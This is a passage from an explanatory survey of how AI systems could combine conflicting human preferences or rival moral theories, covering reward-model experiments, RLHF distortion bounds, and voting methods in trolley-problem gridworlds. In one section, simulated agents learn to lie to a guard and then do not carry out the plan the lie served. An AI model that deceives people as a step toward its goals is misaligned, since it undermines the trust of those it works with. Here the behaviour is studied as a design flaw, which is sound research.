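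Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case in which the hidden context is whether annotators were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The AI company Anthropic had collected a separate set of comparisons for each value, and Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, using prompts designed to make chatbots misbehave.

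| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores and caution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row learns a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and rates the answer by a score near the bottom of that distribution. An answer that is very helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution, so its rating is low. The improvement comes from this caution, since the same model without it preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time. This approach protects harmlessness more than an average does without anyone stating an exchange rate, but someone still has to choose how cautious to be. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

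Later work qualifies the result about Borda counts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports findings that RLHF follows majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and that developers can make it do so by reweighting the data during fitting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions, so developers choose such a rule whenever they choose an objective.

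### What comparisons leave out

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility a training method can lose by relying on comparisons. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility that was possible. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each user chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with the same β.

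They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited users. If a user would pick her worst answer over her best 1% of the time, β is about 4.60 and the limit is about 2.34.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't show which answer is special. In this population, 2.3% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining users give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, while the majority barely prefers the others, so overall every answer wins half of its comparisons. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.023 and the others about 0.01, but no method can do better than guess which answer is special. The utility difference behind a strong preference is 100 times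 as large as that behind a weak one, but it shifts the chance of winning a single comparison by only about 43 times as much.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. With a β of 4.60, the distortion of RLHF is above 2.34 and at most about 5.5, provided the chatbot is free to give any answer. In practice, developers also keep the chatbot close to the model they started from. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which answers to compare.

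These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires most comparisons to involve an answer the chatbot can almost never give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do if the compared answers come from the starting model. A ratio of utilities also depends on where zero is set. If every user got 1 extra unit of utility from any answer, the ratio in the example would fall from 2.34 to about 1.01, although choosing the wrong answer would lose as much utility as before.

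The assumption of a shared β is more important for comparing valuations. It implies that two users who choose between a pair of answers with the same reliability have the same amount at stake, which gives their utilities a common unit. In reality, one of them might care more but choose no more reliably because they are in a hurry. The theorem therefore shows that comparisons can be insufficient even with a common unit. Without that assumption, it is unclear what average utility would mean.

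More data from each person would help with the first problem. If one user answered the same question many times, her answers would reveal the differences between her utilities, provided her β were known. Repetition alone cannot reveal β. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions it takes to rank AI models by average utility.

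Another response is to give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for chatbots that know something about their users. It achieves the best possible guarantee for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison per user. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the chatbot is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means the group loses almost nothing.

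Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But they also assume that everyone has the same β, and personalisation works only if each person can have a separate answer, as they can with coffee. The reservoir agent has to choose one plan for both the customers and the town.

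### Values without a utility function

All these methods assume that a utility function can represent what each person values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the wider view behind these methods "preferentist". On this view, people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, and an AI system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

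Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' most relevant objection here is that some values are incommensurable. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. Such preferences violate completeness, one of the axioms behind utility functions, so no utility function can represent them. They cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

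They also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and from values such as honesty, health and beauty. They propose modelling a decision in three stages:

1. Evaluate: judge the options separately by each relevant value.
2. Commensurate: weigh these judgements against each other where possible, in a way that can depend on the context, and leave some options unranked.
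3. Decide: choose an action that fits the resulting, possibly incomplete, ranking.

An assistance game combines the first two stages in a single reward function. A robot that learns θ learns how someone trades paperclips for staples, but not why, so it has little basis for predicting how she would trade either for something new. Keeping the stages separate would at least show where an exchange rate came from, and would let the agent report when no such rate exists.

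Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that, instead of satisfying preferences, an AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards, which should differ between systems. The reservoir agent would follow the standards of a good water manager. Customers, residents and the water company might agree, for example, that safe drinking water comes before contracted deliveries, and that the agent should warn customers before it cuts their supply.

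This proposal has a clear advantage over learning from behaviour, since it specifies who has the authority to set the trade-off and gives them a chance to discuss it. But standards rarely settle every choice. If the agreement requires the agent to protect at least six life-years, it permits both sharing and diverting, and the agent must still pick one. If it picks without a plan each time, it may make a series of choices that is worse on every valuation than another series it could have made, like the agent whose exchange rate shifted between Monday and Tuesday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires an agent's choices to fit one utility function, and argue that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation. An agent can do this by remembering its earlier choices, but those choices then partly determine what it does next, and the stakeholders would presumably want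 a say in that too.

Negotiated standards could also reflect the prejudices of those who negotiate them. *Position* (2026), which shares the doubts about combining everyone's preferences into a single target, argues that AI alignment should start from a non-negotiable minimum standard, and accepts that this would exclude a vast range of people's actual preferences. Such a standard would settle some comparisons in advance, because one side would not count. Whoever decides what belongs in the standard could not defend the decision just by pointing out that most people prefer it.

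## AI systems built to act on several moral theories

Researchers have built a few systems that combine the verdicts of rival moral theories. Experiments with these systems show which assumptions the rules for combining verdicts need in practice.

Kyle Bogosian made what seems to be the first proposal of this kind for AI, in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017). He gave two reasons for not building a machine around one theory. Engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about ethics would find it hard to cooperate on such a machine, and with so many rival theories, any single one is unlikely to be right. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set out his procedure in four steps:

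1. Merge the theories that share a unit by averaging their scores, weighted by credence.
2. Give theories that only rank options their Borda scores.
3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation over a representative set of actions.
4. Weight the results by credence, add them up and choose the option with the highest total.

The procedure closely follows MacAskill's advice for people. It scores a fixed list of options, but an AI agent usually takes a long series of small actions, each affecting its later options. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that philosophers had rarely considered such sequences. Their 2021 paper presented the first agents trained to act under moral uncertainty.

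### Trolley problems in a gridworld

Ecoffet and Lehman used a gridworld, a simple simulation in which the agent moves one square at a time. A runaway trolley is heading towards X people, where X is between 1 and 10. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto another track and hits whoever is there. In some versions, the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it.

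The agent divides its credence between two theories. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing the man as worse than using the switch.

| Version | Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch, hitting one person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
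| Double | Switch, hitting two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Harm a large number of people (in addition to the classic actions) | −300 | −10 |

The two theories' scores have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman show the effect by changing the deontological score for using the switch from −1 to −10, which leaves that theory's preferences unchanged. With equal credence in each theory and five people on the track, an agent that adds the weighted scores uses the switch when the score is −1 and does nothing when it is −10.

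Ecoffet and Lehman aimed for "proportional say", meaning that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of the numbers it uses. Designers could set the credences themselves or survey the people affected. The experiments covered the whole range of credences. They trained the agents on many different credences so that designers could change them later without retraining.

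The researchers judged the agents by whether their decisions looked reasonable. They expected an agent to use the switch more readily as X rises, choose a sensible compromise when there is one, and ignore an action that is worst on both theories. These standards are plausible, but the researchers chose them themselves, and no one compared the agents' decisions with human judgements.

### Voting with a budget

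The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a neural network that learns to vote for whatever scores best on that theory. At each step, a network can cast votes of any size for or against each action. The agent multiplies each network's votes by its theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. All the networks start with the same budget, and larger votes use up more of it. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, and not to the Nash bargaining solution, which is a different method.

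Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied each theory's votes, rather than its budget, by its credence to avoid a problem like the one Sophie had with My Favourite Theory. Suppose instead that a theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote of size v uses v² of that budget. Deontology, with credence 0.4, can cast √0.4, or about 0.63 votes, against 0.77 for utilitarianism, with credence 0.6. If the designers divide deontology into two versions with credence 0.2 each, the versions can together cast 2 × √0.2, or about 0.89 votes, and deontology wins.

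In the classic trolley problem, the theory with more credence won the Nash vote whether the trolley was about to hit two people or ten, because both networks used all their votes on their preferred action. The stakes mattered when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing how many people the second would involve, because a network could gain by saving votes when little was at stake in the first.

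In the double problem, Nash voting almost never chose the switch. When X is 10, switching is only one unit worse than the best action on each theory, while pushing the man and doing nothing are each much worse than that on one of the theories. But the network with more credence could impose its preferred action without compromising. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks without telling them in advance which theory they would face, the agent sometimes chose the switch, so strategic voting seems to be part of the cause of the earlier result. The networks learned to vote strategically, which Newberry and Ord could rule out by stipulation for the delegates in their imaginary parliament.

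### Averaging the variance over situations

The second method, variance voting, replaces tactical votes with the theories' actual scores, rescaled to equal variance. In situation s, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

C(T₁) × [Q₁(s, a) − M₁(s)] / σ₁ + C(T₂) × [Q₂(s, a) − M₂(s)] / σ₂

Here Q₁(s, a) is the total future choiceworthiness, on the first theory, of taking action a in situation s and then following the agent's overall policy. M₁(s) is the average of Q₁ over the available actions. To find σ₁, the agent calculates the variance of Q₁ across the available actions in each situation, averages this variance over the situations it meets, and takes the square root.

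The averaging makes the method sensitive to stakes. When σ₁ is the same in every situation, a larger gap between two actions produces a larger difference in votes. If the agent instead rescaled each situation separately, the theory with more credence would determine every choice between two actions, as it does under other narrow methods.

For example, in a simplified version of the classic problem, the agent chooses once between using the switch and doing nothing. The two actions differ in value by X − 1 under utilitarianism and always by 1 under deontology. If X is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 10, σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, so one deontological unit counts as much as 5.2 utilitarian units. With equal credences, the agent should use the switch when X is above about 6.2.

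Ecoffet and Lehman also derive this rule from Nash voting. They assume that a theory's votes must be a rescaled copy of its scores and that each vote uses up budget equal to its square. A theory then gets the most influence from its budget by subtracting the mean in each situation and dividing by σ. The proof also assumes that the agent's votes do not affect which situations it meets, a strong assumption for an agent that acts in sequence.

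In the experiments, the agent using variance voting used the switch more often as X rose, even with only one decision to make. In the double problem, it chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close.

But as with other broad methods, the exchange rate depends on what the agent encounters. If accidents in the simplified problem could involve up to 100 people instead of 10, one deontological unit would be worth about 57 utilitarian units. With equal credences, the agent would then let the trolley hit 50 people rather than switch it towards one, although neither theory's evaluation of that choice would have changed. Designers who add severe accidents to the training simulation, perhaps to make the agent safer, could therefore make it less willing to prevent milder accidents.

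### An action that is worst on both theories

The doomsday action exposed a related weakness in variance voting. Neither theory ever favours this action, but making it available changed the decision from using the switch to doing nothing in many cases. The action carries a penalty of 300 under the utilitarian theory and only 10 under the deontological one. As with the penalty for dumping the reservoir's water, the large utilitarian penalty shrinks the rescaled utilitarian case for using the switch.

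The table applies the same simplified calculation, with ten people on the track.

| Training situations | Utilitarian units per deontological unit | Credence in utilitarianism needed to use the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 people | 5.2 | 37% |
| Up to 10 people, with doomsday | 31 | 78% |
| Up to 100 people | 57 | 86% |

Designers could remove any action that is worse than another on every theory. Ecoffet and Lehman object that this would fail if the agent had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favoured doomsday. They suggest calculating the variance only over actions that the agent takes, but leave this for later work.

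Nash voting did not have this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore recommend neither method for every purpose. They think that, given results like Arrow's theorem, designers have to choose which fault they can best tolerate.

They also considered settling each decision by a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence. Suppose a theory with 0.1% credence favours pressing a button that would shut down the internet forever. An agent that held a new lottery at every step would have about a 63% chance of pressing the button within 1,000 steps. Holding one lottery before deployment would reduce the risk, but different teams might deploy many agents, and each would need its own lottery. Designers might also have to repeat the lottery whenever they changed the credences.

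### Plans that need several steps

In another version, a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. On the deontological theory, lying is wrong, but much less so than pushing. Lying and then not pushing is pointless, because it is worse than doing nothing on the deontological theory and no better on the utilitarian one.

Agents trained by a standard method called Q-learning nevertheless lied in many cases and then did not push the man. Q-learning estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the best possible action will follow. The utilitarian estimate for lying was high because it included the value of pushing the man next, but deontology outvoted utilitarianism at that step. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the "illusion of control".

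They corrected it by basing each theory's estimates on the action that the combined policy would take next, so the utilitarian value of lying is high only if the agent will go on to push the man. This is a practical counterpart to Gustafsson's argument about series of choices. A rule that looks sensible at each step can carry out a plan that no theory supports, and here better predictions were enough to prevent that.

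Variance voting can also fail to settle on a policy. The agent's choices determine which situations it meets, those situations determine σ, and σ affects its choices. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally credible theories in which going one way gives the second theory a slightly larger variance than the first (1,300 against 1,252). The first theory then prevails, so the agent goes the other way. That reverses the variances, and the agent switches back. Ecoffet and Lehman expect that going each way half the time would be stable.

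None of Ecoffet and Lehman's main experiments with variance voting cycled in this way, although one oscillated slightly. Nash voting was often unstable. They did only one full training run for each variant, and where the results kept shifting, they chose by eye the plot that seemed most representative. The experiments are good evidence that these faults can occur, but they do not show how common the faults would be in realistic settings.

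### Language models trained on three theories

Takeshita and colleagues applied Bogosian's procedure to written descriptions of actions. They trained three copies of a language model, DeBERTa-v3, on parts of a dataset called ETHICS that correspond to utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The models' outputs are quite different quantities:

- The utilitarian model gives each action a number representing well-being.
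- The deontological model estimates the probability that the action is permissible.
- The virtue model picks the most fitting of 695 words for character traits, such as "honest", and the score is how positive that word is.

Takeshita and colleagues put the three models' scores on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation. Bogosian had proposed calculating the standard deviation over a representative set of actions, so that an agent could tell whether a choice was important or trivial on a given theory. Such a set is hard to choose, so Takeshita and colleagues used only the actions under consideration. When there are two actions, this makes the gap between their scores the same size for every model. Because Takeshita and colleagues also gave the theories equal credence, the procedure in that case amounts to a majority vote of the three models.

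The equal credences were based on a survey in which 32% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. Philosophers' support for a theory is some evidence for it, but treating the percentages as probabilities that the theories are true requires a further assumption.

In one test, the models judged short descriptions from the part of ETHICS about common-sense morality. The utilitarian model agreed with the dataset's answers 76.5% of the time, the deontological model 71.5%, the virtue model 77.1% and the combination 82.3%. This improvement does not show that the scale was right, because combining imperfect judges often cancels out some of their errors. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 75% of the time, would be right about 84% of the time.

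Three doctoral students in philosophy also compared the combination with Delphi, a language model trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements. The combination's answers matched the students' judgements in 14 of 16 pairs of actions, and Delphi's answers matched them in 13. All three said that neither system would help an expert think about a moral problem, and two said the same about non-experts, because the systems gave no reasons.

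Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not represent their theories well. The people who created the utilitarian data considered only the well-being of the person described, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues also did not test the system on moral dilemmas, where the exchange rate between theories would matter most, because any positive weights give the same answer when all three models score the same action highest.

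The paper uses moral theories because common-sense morality may be wrong, but its main test of the combined system is agreement with common-sense morality. According to the paper, a system should not match common sense perfectly, but people would not use one that departed from it too far. It is unclear how such a test could tell a moral improvement from an error.

### Planning by imagined regret

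In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025), stakeholders such as a system's owners, regulators and the people it affects choose the moral theories and rank them instead of assigning credences. Theories can share a rank if the stakeholders are unsure which matters more. The system then evaluates plans by each theory's own standard, which can be a number or just whether a plan breaks a rule, without putting the theories on a common scale.

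The system chooses between plans using "hypothetical retrospection", an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome of a plan, it checks whether there would be good reason to regret the decision. For example, a company could develop a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If the drug research fails, the company has nothing to regret, because the attempt was reasonable, but if it makes the beauty product, it can regret giving up the chance to save lives.

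In the system, an outcome of one plan counts against an outcome of another if it is better on some theory and that theory also favoured its plan in advance. Kolker and colleagues call each such case an attack. The system chooses the plan with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is

N(plan) = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability × number of attacks

A higher-ranked theory can block attacks from theories below it. If it favours a plan, lower-ranked theories cannot count against that plan.

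The system does not need an exchange rate, but it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In the reservoir example, suppose the theories about promises and health have the same rank and the outcomes are certain. Keep faces two attacks because share and divert both protect more life-years. Divert faces two because keep and share both earn more reward. Share also faces two, one from keep and one from divert. The result is a three-way tie, as under the Borda rule, and share gets no credit for doing fairly well on both theories. If the system includes practical goals, the cheapest of the tied plans wins, so the choice would depend on cost, which belongs to neither theory.

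Ranks are also a crude substitute for credences. Stakeholders who think one theory is 60% likely to be right must either treat it as equal to its rival or give it priority in every conflict.

Kolker and colleagues tested the system on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour, Carla. A new supply is 200 minutes away. For every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla a 10% chance. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

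| Ranking of theories | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Both equal, plus an equally ranked ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

Kolker and colleagues judged the results by whether they matched intuition, and most people would probably agree that Hal may take the insulin. When they replaced the ban on stealing with a theory that allows it with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could. They recommend the system only for small problems, because the number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially. Hal's problem had 286 combinations of situation and time.

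### Scores and weights from language models

Large language models can apply many moral theories without separate training for each. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, take an agent that has already learned a task through reinforcement learning and train it further with an "ethical layer" in place of human feedback. According to Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, their system scores each possible action from five moral perspectives, briefly explains each score and combines the results. It favours the action that best completes the task and has the highest combined moral score.

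Putting every score in the same numerical form does not give the perspectives a common unit. If each perspective scores actions between the same two limits, the designers have given them equal ranges, much as range normalisation does. The choice of perspectives also affects how much weight each view gets. If all five count equally and two usually agree, the view those two share gets twice the weight of any other.

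Yaacov's main objection is that the moral scores affect how the agent pursues its goal, but not whether it should pursue the goal at all. In his example, a team wants to launch a weather balloon to collect useful data, but every available launch site would destroy a village's only source of clean water. An agent that simply chose the site with the best moral score would never consider whether to launch. Designers could answer this objection by adding "do not launch" to the list of actions, provided the agent's reward for completing the task did not outweigh the moral scores. Ensuring this again requires an exchange rate between the reward and the moral scores.

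Yaacov also discusses a 2024 system by Pierre Dognin and colleagues that merges short recommendations from several perspectives into one response. The system learns from similar cases how much weight to give each perspective. Yaacov argues that careful deliberation can change how people understand a situation, so weights learned in advance may no longer fit.

Yaacov also rejects Bogosian's starting point. He argues that moral theories can each capture part of the truth, so disagreement between them is not just uncertainty about which one is correct. He imagines a care robot whose patient, Mr Johnson, has severe cognitive impairment and is violently resisting treatment. The best response combines light sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance, and no single theory would have produced it. The example makes a persuasive case for inventing new options, which none of the voting methods do. But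 Yaacov's proposed system would still learn weights for competing considerations, and the problem of setting them would remain even though they would represent importance instead of probability.

Szabo and Modgil define a theory's credence as the share of a population that supports it. Researchers could estimate this from surveys about simplified dilemmas, but people's answers may not apply to the situations a machine faces. Szabo and Modgil would reduce the credence of rule-based theories in unforeseen situations, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles. The example supports making an exception to the rule, but it less clearly shows that a rule-based theory is less likely to be true or that fewer people would support it.

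Two projects from 2026 use the vocabulary of moral uncertainty without comparing how much is at stake under each theory. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a system that represents moral reasoning about a case as a probability distribution over ethical theories, instead of giving one verdict. Its benchmark contains 450 cases covering 15 subtypes of theory. The distribution can show how much the theories compete, but an agent choosing between options would also need to know how strongly each theory favours each option.

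*MET* (2026) prompts a language model to select suitable ways of reasoning about a situation. For moral uncertainty, the options include following one theory, comparing several without a single measure, choosing the answer most likely to be right, maximising expected value, and choosing the least harmful outcome. The prompt gives no method for putting theories on a common scale for the expected-value calculation. The paper measures success partly by macro F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, on moral questions in English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese.

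The choice of method can matter as much as the credences. In Gustafsson's first example of going up or down, choosing the answer most likely to be right selects up, while maximising expected value selects down if the theories share the same units of value. A language model that chooses its method separately for each situation could reverse its decision without changing its moral beliefs. Over a series of decisions, it could reach a result that is worse on every theory.
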